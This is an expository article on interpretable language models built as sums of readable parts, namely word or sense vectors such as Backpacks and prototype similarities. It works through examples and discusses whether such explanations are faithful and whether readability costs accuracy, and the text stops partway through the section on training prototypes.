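# Bag-of-words and prototype structure in interpretable language models

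## Explaining a prediction by its words or by similar examples

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Nearly all current models are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through millions or billions of arithmetic steps whose intermediate numbers carry no labels. Interpretability research tries to find out why a network gave the output it did. Much of this research examines models after training, but a smaller line of work designs models whose predictions are already divided into parts that a person can read. In one family of these models, the parts are contributions from the individual words of the text, which the model adds up. In another, the parts are prototypes, which are learned vectors that each stand for a group of similar passages in the training text.

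### From a context to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are likely; refrigerator is not. To produce such a ranking, a neural model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The body of the network, or backbone, usually of the type called a Transformer, turns the tokens into a hidden state $z$, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarises the text so far. A matrix $W$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary then multiplies the hidden state and gives every candidate token a score, its logit: $\ell = Wz$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

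$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 2 for "blue", 1 for "clear" and −3 for "refrigerator". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

Both families of readable models depend on the fact that multiplication by $W$ is linear. If the hidden state is a sum of two vectors, $z = a + b$, then $Wz = Wa + Wb$, so each vector's contribution to every logit can be calculated exactly. This kind of explanation is exact for logits but not for probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of "clear" multiplies its odds relative to any other word by about 2.7, but how much its probability rises depends on all the other logits.

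Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. It minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over those tokens, where $p is the probability the network gave each one. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, usually measured on text kept out of training. A model that gives the true next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three positions has a perplexity of 4, the same as a model that spreads its probability evenly over four candidates each time. Lower perplexity is better, but only models with the same vocabulary and test text can be compared fairly. Two models can reach equal perplexity through quite different computations, so a model with a readable design may be able to match one without.

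### Adding up the words

The simplest readable model of text is a linear classifier over a bag of words. A bag of words records which words a text contains and how often, and ignores their order. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, the classifier gives each word a weight, adds the weights up, and calls the review favourable if the total is above zero. Here are some invented weights:

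| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| good | +2.0 |
| charming | +1.5 |
| not | −0.5 |
| dull | −2.0 |
| any other word | 0 |

"A good film with a charming cast and a dull plot" scores 2.0 for "good", 1.5 for "charming" and −2.0 for "dull". The total is +1.5, so the review counts as favourable. This sum fully explains the prediction. Deleting "charming" lowers the score by 1.5 in any review that contains it.

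"Not good" also scores −0.5 + 2.0 = +1.5, so the classifier labels it favourable. No choice of weights can fix this, because "not" would need a negative weight to bring "good" below zero and a positive weight to bring "dull" above it. The classifier also cannot tell "good, not dull" from "dull, not good", because the two contain the same words and so both score −0.5. Adding "not good" to the table as its own unit would handle that phrase, but "not at all good" would then need an entry too, and there is no end to such variations.

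Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, applied the bag of words to word prediction. Their continuous bag-of-words model, one of the two models known as word2vec, predicts a missing word $x_c$ from its neighbours; it did best with four words before the gap and four after. Each neighbour $x_i$ has a learned vector $v_{x_i}$. The model averages these vectors and multiplies the result by an output matrix $U$:

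$$p(x_c \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(U \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{x_i}\right)$$

Every neighbour thus adds $Uv_{x_i}/n$ to the logits, and one can read off its contribution to each candidate word just as in the film-review classifier. Like that classifier, the model ignores word order, since every neighbour gets the weight $1/n$ regardless of position. In a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) called this an inherent limitation, along with the difficulty of representing idiomatic phrases such as "Air Canada", whose meaning cannot easily be obtained by combining "Air" and "Canada". *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Backpack, which keeps the sum over words but uses a Transformer to compute the weights from the text in order.

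### Comparing with known cases

People also justify a classification by pointing to a case they already know, as when a radiologist compares a suspicious shadow with typical tumours. Artificial intelligence researchers have long used the term case-based reasoning for methods that handle a new problem by comparing it with old ones. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) builds this approach into a deep image classifier. For handwritten digits, an encoder compresses each image to 40 numbers. The network measures the squared distance from this code to each of 15 learned prototype vectors, and weighted sums of these distances give the logits for the ten digits. A decoder turns the prototypes into images that people can inspect.

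Nothing so far stops a prototype from drifting to a place where no real image lies. Li and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training objective. With $f(x_i)$ for the code of training image $i$ and $p_j$ for prototype $j$, they are

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j\rVert^2$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype towards some training image, and $R_2$ pulls every training image towards some prototype. In an experiment with pictures of cars, leaving out $R_1$ produced prototypes that did not look like real images, and leaving out $R_2$ produced some that closely resembled one another. Even with both penalties, a prototype's appearance can mislead. One digit prototype looked like a 2 but also had strong weights for 7 and 8.

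Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, moved from whole images to parts of images. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of birds with ten prototypes for each species, in four steps:

1. Encode: a convolutional network, the standard type for images, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch.
2. Compare: for each prototype, the network takes the squared distance $d^2$ to every patch, converts it into a similarity $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$ (with $\epsilon$ a small constant), and keeps the highest value in the grid.
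3. Weigh: it multiplies each similarity by a learned weight that links the prototype to a species.
4. Decide: the weighted similarities add up to one logit per species, and softmax gives the probabilities.

In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype of that species' head with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing matched a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.392. Chen and colleagues also replaced the decoder with a projection step, which periodically overwrites each prototype during training with the code of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. The picture shown for each prototype therefore comes from a photograph of a real bird. They prove that this step leaves a correct and sufficiently confident prediction unchanged, under conditions that essentially require the prototypes not to move far.

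The prototype layer in these networks is readable, but the encoder below it is an ordinary deep network, and the comparison does not explain why two patches get similar codes. Li and colleagues claim only that a user can partially trace the path to a classification. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, later found the heat maps of matching parts misleading. Some language models now use prototypes too. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, name both image classifiers as the inspiration for PRISM, which splits the final hidden state into a few prototypes and a remainder. The Prototype Transformer (ProtoT, 2026) uses prototypes instead of self-attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer passes information between positions.

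### Built-in explanations and faithful ones

In all these models, the terms shown to the reader as an explanation are terms in the model's own calculation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate tool applied to a finished model. The post-hoc tool closest to a prototype layer is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the finished model's hidden states. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, $z \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero. The original model computes with $z$, not this approximation, so the explanation omits whatever the sum leaves out. Ley and colleagues also argue that the directions in sparse dictionaries in general can lie away from any real hidden state, which makes them hard to connect with training text.

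An explanation built into a model can still be a poor one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because they would trust the sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its output. Therefore, neither user performance nor human approval of an explanation measures its faithfulness. The same objection applies to a language-model judge, a separate language model that scores or labels texts in place of human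 raters. Ley and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 in this way to name PRISM's prototypes, and they present the names only as light summaries of surface behaviour.

Better tests of faithfulness can show that an explanation is wrong. In an erasure test, researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. In forward simulation, people who see only the input and the explanation try to predict the output. Neither test is conclusive. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass perfectly and call for judging faithfulness by degree.

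They also warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must be proved. Their example is attention weights, which researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view. The warning also applies to word sums and prototypes. The terms add up to the logits by algebra, but whether a term means what its label suggests has to be tested. If an opaque backbone sets the weight of each term, the explanation includes the weight but not the reason for it.

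### Whether readability costs accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for building interpretability into models instead of explaining them post hoc. She argues that an explanation that always matched the model would be equal to it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of them. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions can misdescribe how the model makes them. For example, a risk score for re-arrest might use only age and criminal record, but because both correlate with race in the data, a rule based on race could closely match the score while giving a false account of how it is computed.

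Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 factors that American courts use. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant gains. Rudin explains such cases by noting that many models usually come close to the best accuracy on a finite dataset. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She offers this as a reason to look for one, but it doesn't prove that one exists for any particular dataset.

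Her strongest evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, and she limits her strongest claim to data of that kind. Raw text is different, so prototype networks for images are a closer comparison, and their results are mixed. Li and colleagues reached 99.22% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network, and 93.5% on cars, compared with 94.2%. In Chen and colleagues' tests on birds, the result depended on the encoder. Two of the six encoders did better with prototypes, by up to 2.9 percentage points, and four did worse, by up to 3.5.

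The opposing view is that requiring interpretability limits accuracy, because a constraint shrinks the set of models that training can reach, and the best model in a smaller set cannot beat the best in the larger set that contains it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) gives language as an example, arguing that its unknown and very complex structure calls for highly flexible architectures, which are hard to interpret. The argument is sound about the best possible models, but training on finite data seldom finds those, and a smaller set can be easier to search well. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as such a restriction and conclude that a trade-off may or may not appear, depending on whether the restriction adds to the expected error.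 According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when no accurate model is interpretable. Theory alone cannot establish whether this is true for language.

Recent results disagree on whether making a language model interpretable reduces its performance. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports interpretable models that match their opaque equivalents and calls the trade-off an artefact of design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds a small performance gap that stayed constant as training compute grew a thousandfold. A survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), cautions that interpretability constraints may still limit models in practice and that most designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

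For word sums and prototypes, direct evidence of how much the constraint reduces performance comes from matched training runs, in which researchers train a readable model and an unconstrained baseline on the same data with the same recipe. These runs don't show whether the explanations are any good. Reading the words a vector weights most heavily, or the passages nearest to a prototype, suggests what that part of the model encodes but tests little beyond plausibility. A stronger test is to remove or rescale the part and check whether the output changes as its label implies. When training passages are presented as evidence for a prediction, researchers can trace whether those passages influenced it, and the strictest check is to retrain the model without them. Tests with readers can show whether people understand an explanation well enough to use it. Researchers can also alter the input to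 see whether the explanation changes when the computation does. Swapping two words, as in "good, not dull" and "dull, not good", is a small test of this kind.

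## Language models that sum word vectors

In the Backpack model of Hewitt and colleagues, each word has a few vectors that stay the same in every context, and an ordinary Transformer computes the weight of each vector in the sum. The model is called a Backpack because it is like a bag of words but more orderly.

### How a Backpack makes a prediction

Suppose the context consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the model has to predict the next one. The model has a matrix $E$ with one row of $d$ numbers for every token in its vocabulary. A small feed-forward network, FF, takes the row $e_x$ that belongs to token $x$ and returns $k$ new vectors of length $d$:

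$$C(x)_1, \dots, C(x)_k = \mathrm{FF}(e_x)$$

These are the sense vectors of $x$. The model computes them from the token alone, so "nurse" has the same sense vectors in every text. Training shapes them only to help predict the next token, and despite their name, they do not correspond to dictionary senses.

One feed-forward network computes the sense vectors for all words. Learning each one separately would take about 804,000 vectors (16 senses for each of 50,257 tokens), or some 618 million parameters at 768 numbers per vector, the standard length for a Transformer of this size. With the shared network, the senses add only 46 million parameters to a Transformer of 124 million, and the whole model roughly matches the perplexity of that Transformer on its own. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the sharing may also explain why senses with the same number tend to play related roles for different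 words.

The Transformer processes the same context and produces a hidden state $h_j$ at every position. A final layer turns the hidden states into contextualization weights. For each sense number $s$, it multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a learned matrix $Q_s$ and the hidden state at each position $j$ by another matrix $K_s$, and takes the dot product of the two results. Softmax converts these scores into weights:

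$$\alpha_{sj} = \frac{\exp(Q_s h_n \cdot K_s h_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(Q_s h_n \cdot K_s h_m)}$$

No weight is negative, and the weights for each sense number add up to 1 across the context. If sense 10 of "nurse" has a weight of 0.5, the weights for sense 10 of all the other tokens add up to 0.5.

The model then adds up all the sense vectors in the context, each multiplied by its weight, and multiplies the result by $E$ to get the logits $\ell$:

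$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{s=1}^{k} \alpha_{sj}\, C(x_j)_s, \qquad \ell = Eo = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{s=1}^{k} \alpha_{sj}\, E\,C(x_j)_s$$

The vector $E\,C(x_j)_s$ contains one score for every token in the vocabulary. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (Sun and Hewitt, 2023) describes these scores as the meaning of the sense. They depend only on the word $x_j$, so they are the same wherever it appears, and context determines only how important the sense is.

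Transformers like GPT-2 stabilise training by rescaling the final hidden state before multiplying it by the output matrix. A Backpack can't do this and keep its sum linear, because the rescaling would make the size of each term depend on all the others. Sun and Hewitt blame the lack of this step for unstable training, in which the sense vectors could change abruptly on low-quality batches of text and the gradients exploded. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, rescale each sense vector separately when the model creates it, which leaves the sum linear.

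The summed vectors belong to tokens, which are not always words, and a sense of a short word fragment can be hard to interpret. The problem is acute in Chinese because most words consist of several characters, and Sun and Hewitt's model treats each character as a token. Sun and Hewitt found that the relative weights of a word's characters vary by no more than 20% across contexts in over 90% of cases. A fixed mixture of character senses can therefore represent a word that has no vectors of its own.

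### Models that fit the formula and models that do not

With $k = 1$ and every weight set to $1/n$, the formula becomes the continuous bag-of-words model of Mikolov and colleagues, in which each word has a single vector. One layer of self-attention also fits the formula. Each of its several heads multiplies every token's embedding by a fixed matrix, then sums the results with softmax weights. The multiplied embedding depends only on the token, so it counts as a sense vector, and each head supplies one sense.

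A complete Transformer does not fit this form, because it stacks many attention layers with nonlinear layers in between. After the first few steps, the vector at "nurse" already contains information from other words, so the vectors that later layers add up no longer belong to single words. Skianis and colleagues measured how far a trained Transformer is from a Backpack by reading sense vectors off its attention matrices. These vectors reproduced the output of a single attention layer with a relative error of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the error for the output of the whole Transformer was 0.85.

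Generalized additive models, a standard tool in statistics, look more like Backpacks than Transformers do. They compute a separate function of each input feature, add the results, and apply a fixed function $\Phi$ such as softmax:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \Phi\big(r_1(x_1) + \dots + r_n(x_n)\big)$$

In an additive model whose features are the words at each position, the term for "nurse" cannot depend on any other word. A Backpack's term for "nurse" includes a weight that the Transformer computes from the whole context, so the other words can affect it. Hewitt and colleagues expect an additive model without such weights to be too weak for language modelling.

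Results on classifiers support the same conclusion. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) compares simple models fitted to the outputs of trained Transformers. SLALOM, which gives each token both a value and an importance, matched the outputs more closely than a generalized additive model with 15 times as many parameters. SLALOM separates a token's value from its importance much as the Backpack separates a sense vector from its weight.

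Deep averaging networks also add word vectors, but they then apply nonlinear layers to the average. A nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values, so one can no longer divide the output among the words. Skianis and colleagues tested this by inserting a small nonlinear network after the weighted sum in a Backpack. The terms for the individual senses then differed from the model's actual logits by a relative error of 0.67, compared with $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in the ordinary Backpack.

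### A worked prediction

With a linear sum, one can follow a single sense through a prediction by hand. Take the context "The nurse said that" and ask how much more probable "she" is than "he" as the next word. The softmax denominator is the same for both words and cancels, so the odds depend only on the difference between their logits:

$$\frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})} = e^{\ell_{\text{she}} - \ell_{\text{he}}}$$

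This difference is called the log-odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one sense of "nurse" scores "she" 2.0 higher than "he", and that its weight in this context is 0.5. It adds 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the log-odds. All the other terms together, including the other senses of "nurse", add 0.2. The total is 1.2, so "she" is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as probable as "he". An editor can now halve the sense or remove it:

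| Sense of "nurse" | Its contribution | Everything else | Log-odds | Odds of "she" over "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| halved | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| removed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

In "The nurse hung up his coat and said that", the same sense might have a weight of 0.1, while everything else, mainly the word "his", adds −1.5. The sense still favours "she", but it contributes just 0.2, so the odds are $e^{-1.3}$, or about 0.27. Removing the sense lowers the odds only to 0.22. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) describes a real edit with this limit. Fine-tuning the sense vectors of "sheriff" raised their scores for words like "her", but the model could still copy a different pronoun from earlier in the text.

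Hewitt and colleagues found a sense vector that carries gender stereotypes in nouns such as "nurse" and "CEO", and they reduced the model's pronoun bias by scaling down that vector.

### What the sum guarantees

The example works because, in every Backpack of this design, a sense's scores do not depend on the context and its weight is never negative. The context can therefore change how strongly a sense favours "she" over "he", but it cannot make that sense favour "he" instead. Editing a sense also leaves the weights for a given context unchanged, because the Transformer computes them from the embeddings and not from the sense vectors.

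The weights stay unchanged only if the editor changes the sense vector itself. Changing the row of $E$ for "nurse" would also change the Transformer's input, and changing the shared feed-forward network would affect the senses of every word. When the model writes a longer text, even an edit to the sense vector itself can still change the weights, because once the edit leads the model to produce a different word, the context for later words is different.

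Skianis and colleagues checked the decomposition's arithmetic on trained models. At 300 positions in held-out text, they removed, one at a time, the ten terms that contributed most to the target token's logit. Each removal changed the logit by the term's computed contribution, up to rounding error.

However, with a context of 512 tokens and 16 senses per token, the decomposition has 8,192 terms for every logit, so in practice a reader sees only the largest. In Skianis and colleagues' ordinary Backpack, removing the top ten terms made the target token about 33 times less probable on average, while removing ten random terms had almost no effect. Keeping only the top ten made the target about four times less probable than in the full model, so a list of ten terms can still leave out a good deal of the prediction.

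### What the weights hide

The decomposition of the nurse example shows the weight 0.5 but not how the Transformer computed it. Because the Transformer computes the weights from the whole context, removing a term from the sum is different from removing a word from the text. In the film-review classifier of the previous section, the two had the same effect. Deleting "nurse" from the input of a Backpack makes the Transformer recompute the weights of all the remaining words, so one cannot predict the outcome from the contributions of "nurse" in the original sum.

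A word can also affect a prediction while contributing little to the sum itself. Suppose "not" changes a prediction mainly by lowering the weight on a sense of "good". The decomposition would then show a small contribution from "good" and perhaps a negligible one from "not", so a reader could not tell from the terms that "not" had caused the change.

Hewitt and colleagues answer the question of whether Backpacks are inherently interpretable with "No, but we believe no architecture is." In their view, an architecture offers tools that suit some purposes and not others, and the Backpack's advantage is its guarantees about the effect of an edit. How useful those guarantees are depends on how well the learned senses have specialised. They also caution that listing a sense's highest-scoring words, the usual way to inspect it, shows only a small part of it, since every sense scores the whole vocabulary.

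### How much a weighted sum can express

Hewitt and colleagues themselves raise the more serious possibility that a sufficiently complex Transformer could treat the sense vectors as an arbitrary basis if a context supplies at least $d$ linearly independent ones. With the right coefficients, $d$ linearly independent $d$-dimensional vectors can add up to any $d$-dimensional vector. The Transformer could then compute the whole prediction internally and use the sense vectors only to write out the result. Every term in the sum would still be exact, but the words that a sense favours would reveal nothing about its role in the prediction.

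The softmax rules out the extreme version. An arbitrary basis requires coefficients of any size and either sign, whereas the weights for each sense number are non-negative and sum to one. For each $s$, the model can therefore only take a weighted average of the vectors $C(x_1)_s, \dots, C(x_n)_s$, and the output is the sum of $k$ such averages. Skianis and colleagues state this in geometric terms:

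$$o \in \sum_{s=1}^{k} \mathrm{conv}\{C(x_1)_s, \dots, C(x_n)_s\}$$

Here conv stands for the convex hull of a set of points, the set of all their weighted averages. For three points, it is the filled triangle with those points as its corners.

In a context of one token, every weight must be 1, so the output is the sum of that token's sense vectors. The Transformer has no influence on the prediction, which depends only on the sense vectors and $E$. A Backpack of this kind must also make the same prediction after twenty copies of a token as after one, because any weights that sum to one give the same total.

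The output can vary more when the context contains more different tokens. With 16 senses, $n$ different tokens let it vary in at most $16(n-1)$ independent directions. The four words of "The nurse said that", treated as one token each, allow at most 48 directions out of 768, so the Transformer is far from able to output any result it computes. With 49 or more different tokens, the output can in principle vary in all 768 directions, though only within a bounded region. Many sets of weights can then produce the same output, and the architecture does not favour the set that a reader would find most sensible. The constraint therefore resolves the worry only for short contexts. For long ones, only inspection and experiments on trained models can show how they use their senses.

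Another common objection is that adding vectors is too weak to handle, for instance, negation. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a Transformer that recognises the negation can shift the weights, as long as the context contains the necessary sense vectors. In "not good", it could move weight away from the senses of "good" that predict praise and towards senses of "not" that predict complaints. This solves the problem the film-review classifier had, where "not" had to have the same weight everywhere. However, Hewitt and colleagues say they do not know whether Backpacks are in general as expressive as Transformers.

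The reply has a limit, because a weight can be zero but not negative. In an example from Skianis and colleagues, a Backpack can mix the financial and river senses of "bank" in any proportion, but it has no direct way to subtract the river sense's contribution from a prediction.

They make the limit precise for a model with one sense per word. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose the model must output $u$ after the first word alone and $v$ after the second word alone. After both words together, it must output $1.5u - 0.5v$. Weighted averages of $u$ and $v$ lie on the line segment between them, and the point on that segment nearest the target is $u$. The squared error is therefore at least $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, however powerful the Transformer is.

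With two senses per word, the model can avoid the limit. If every word $x$ with target vector $u_x$ has the senses $1.5u_x$ and $-0.5u_x$, the two add up to $u_x$ after a single word, as required. After two words, the model can put all the weight for the first sense on the first word and all of it for the second sense on the second word, which yields exactly $1.5u - 0.5v$.

Skianis and colleagues trained small Backpacks on a task of this kind with six words. With one sense, the squared error on pairs was 0.275, below 0.5 because the models fit single words less accurately in exchange for lower error on pairs. The error was still 0.275 with two senses because training didn't find the exact solution. It fell to 0.092 with four senses and 0.002 with sixteen, the number most Backpacks use.

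The workaround makes the model more expressive but harder to read. The function of a sense such as $-0.5u_x$ is to cancel part of another sense of the same word. Its highest-scoring words would be the ones the other sense scores lowest, and a reader who looked at that list alone would probably misjudge its function. This mild form of the arbitrary basis is possible even under the softmax constraint.

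### Allowing negative weights

Skianis and colleagues' own design permits subtraction openly. In their differential Backpack, two softmax calculations produce two sets of weights for each sense, $p_{sj}$ and $q_{sj}$, and the model subtracts one from the other:

$$\alpha_{sj} = p_{sj} - \lambda_s q_{sj}$$

The model learns a separate $\lambda_s$ for each sense. Weights can now be negative, and the weights for each sense add up to $1 - \lambda_s$ instead of 1. The logits are still a linear sum of sense vectors, so the contribution of each term is still exact. Perplexity improved with 4, 16 and 64 senses, which suggests that cancelling one sense with another does not fully make up for the lack of subtraction in ordinary Backpacks.

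In a sentence about finance, the model gave the river sense of "bank" a weight of −0.50, compared with −0.10 in a sentence about a river. An ordinary Backpack could only leave that sense near zero, at 0.06 and 0.07. The example does not show a clean choice between meanings, because the river sense had a negative weight in both sentences. Subtraction was not mainly a way to choose between meanings in general, either. When Skianis and colleagues disabled it in a trained model, predictions got worse by slightly less after words with many meanings than after words with one.

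Signed weights also remove the Backpack's guarantee that a sense always pushes predictions in the same direction. Every sense in the differential model had positive weights in some contexts and negative weights in others, so a sense that favours "she" in one sentence can favour "he" in another. A reader has to check the sign of the weight in each context to know the direction of the effect.

*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) keeps the non-negative weights and adapts a trained Backpack to another language. Training on pairs of translated sentences makes the two languages' sense mixtures and contextual representations more similar, while a language-modelling loss keeps the output fluent. In the last phase, training freezes the sense vectors and the layer that computes the weights, but continues to update the output matrix and the Transformer beneath. What each sense means can therefore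 still change, because its scores for the vocabulary also depend on the output matrix. Its weight in a given sentence can change too, because the weight depends on the Transformer's hidden states.

### Fixed coefficients for phrases

For classification, a model can do without context-dependent weights altogether. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, use a language model to build a linear classifier and then discard the language model. The method, Aug-Linear, has four steps:

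1. Split each training text into words and short phrases.
2. Feed each phrase $x_i$ separately through a language model, here a version of BERT fine-tuned for the task, to get an embedding $\phi(x_i)$.
3. Add up the embeddings of all the phrases in a text.
4. Fit one weight vector $w$ and a constant $\beta$ that predict the label from this sum.

For two classes, the logit is

$$\beta + w \cdot \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w \cdot \phi(x_i)$$

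The language model processes each phrase without its surrounding text, so a phrase has the same coefficient, $w \cdot \phi(x_i)$, in every text. After training, one can store the coefficients in a table and classify a text using only lookups and addition.

An ordinary linear classifier could also use phrases, but it would have to learn each coefficient separately, and most phrases are too rare for that. In one of Singh and colleagues' datasets, which contains sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occurred only once. Aug-Linear learns only the vector $w$, whose length does not depend on the number of phrases. It can also compute a coefficient for a phrase that never occurred in training.

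"Not bad", for example, received a positive coefficient even though "not" and "bad" each had a negative one. A version trained on single words and pairs gave sensible coefficients to unseen three-word phrases such as "not very amusing". Across many such phrases, its coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human ratings of sentiment, compared with 0.49 for a bag-of-words model trained directly on three-word phrases. This largely removes the earlier need for a separate entry for every variation on "not good", at least for short phrases.

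The coefficients still come from an opaque network, and the table does not explain why "not bad" has its particular value. But the table is finite, so an auditor can read all of it before the classifier runs on any new text. This is impossible with a Backpack's weights because they change with context. Deleting a phrase from the sum also has the same effect on the logit in every text.

Aug-Linear cannot model interactions between phrases that are far apart. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari et al., 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives an example from brain imaging, where the task was to predict activity in small regions of the brain while a person listened to stories. Two regions seemed to respond strongly only when the text contained both a form of "says" and a word such as "me" or "you". If the two words are far apart, no short phrase contains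 both, and a sum of separate coefficients cannot easily represent the combination. In text classification, Aug-Linear was more accurate than a bag of phrases on all four datasets, but a fine-tuned BERT that processed whole texts was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than Aug-Linear.

### Sums over larger or less readable parts

Other additive designs divide the text more coarsely. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (2025) presents CALM, a classifier for texts that come in separate components, such as patient records. A language model processes each component separately, and an output layer specific to that component turns the result into class logits $\ell_i$. CALM averages these logits and adds a constant to get the final logits. Since $\ell_i$ depends only on component $i$, a doctor could see exactly how much each part of a record contributed. Words within a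 component can interact, which makes the model more flexible than a sum over phrases, but the sum does not show which of those words mattered. CALM also cannot represent interactions between components, such as a drug in one part of the record that is dangerous only given a diagnosis in another.

A model can sum one term per token without those terms being the contributions of individual words. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among options supplied with each question, and forced the last stage of such a model to be a sum over positions in the text. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, and Brom concludes that this is not a useful way to get exact explanations. Regardless of accuracy, the terms were not contributions from individual words, because the network before the sum had already mixed information from the whole text into every position.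 A Backpack avoids this mixing by computing each sense vector from one token alone.

The summands need not come from the text at all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits the hidden state $h$ of a Transformer into contributions from known concepts, $\hat{k}$, contributions from unknown concepts, $\hat{u}$, and a remainder $\varepsilon$:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

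During training, the method randomly switches off parts of $\varepsilon$ so that the model learns not to depend on it. Each concept contributes an exact amount to every logit, as a sense does in a Backpack. But the Transformer computes $h$ from the whole context before the split, so a concept's contribution does not show which words produced it.

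## Text classifiers built on prototypes

Prototype classifiers also add up readable terms to get their logits, but each term measures how closely the input resembles one prototype. The explanation for a restaurant review's classification is then a handful of similar reviews or sentences, each with a number showing how much it contributed.

### From similarities to a class

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, adapted the image network of Li and colleagues to text and other sequences. Their model, ProSeNet, has the parts that most later designs share. An encoder $r$ turns a text $x$ into a vector $r(x)$, its code. A bank of $k$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_k$ holds learned vectors of the same length. The model computes a similarity $a_i$ between the code and each prototype, and a linear layer with weights $W$ turns the similarities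 into one logit $z_c$ for each class:

$$a_i = \exp\left(-\lVert r(x) - p_i\rVert^2\right), \qquad z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} W_{ci}\, a_i$$

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. ProSeNet's weights cannot be negative, so resemblance to a prototype can count for a class but not against it.

Take the review "The food was excellent, but we waited an hour for it", and a classifier with three prototypes. All the numbers are invented, and each prototype has a weight for one class only:

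| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Class and weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delicious food" | 0.5 | 0.61 | favourable, 2.0 | 1.22 |
| "Lovely place, friendly staff" | 1.6 | 0.20 | favourable, 1.5 | 0.30 |
| "Slow service, won't be back" | 0.2 | 0.82 | unfavourable, 3.0 | 2.46 |

The favourable class has a logit of 1.52 and the unfavourable class 2.46. Softmax depends only on the difference, 0.94, which gives the unfavourable class a probability of 0.72. Without the third prototype's term, the favourable class would have a probability of 0.82. This calculation gives the exact effect of removing a prototype. As with a Backpack, it does not give the effect of deleting words from the review, which would change all three similarities.

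### Training the prototypes

A prototype can help to separate the classes without lying near any real text. Ming and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of several losses:

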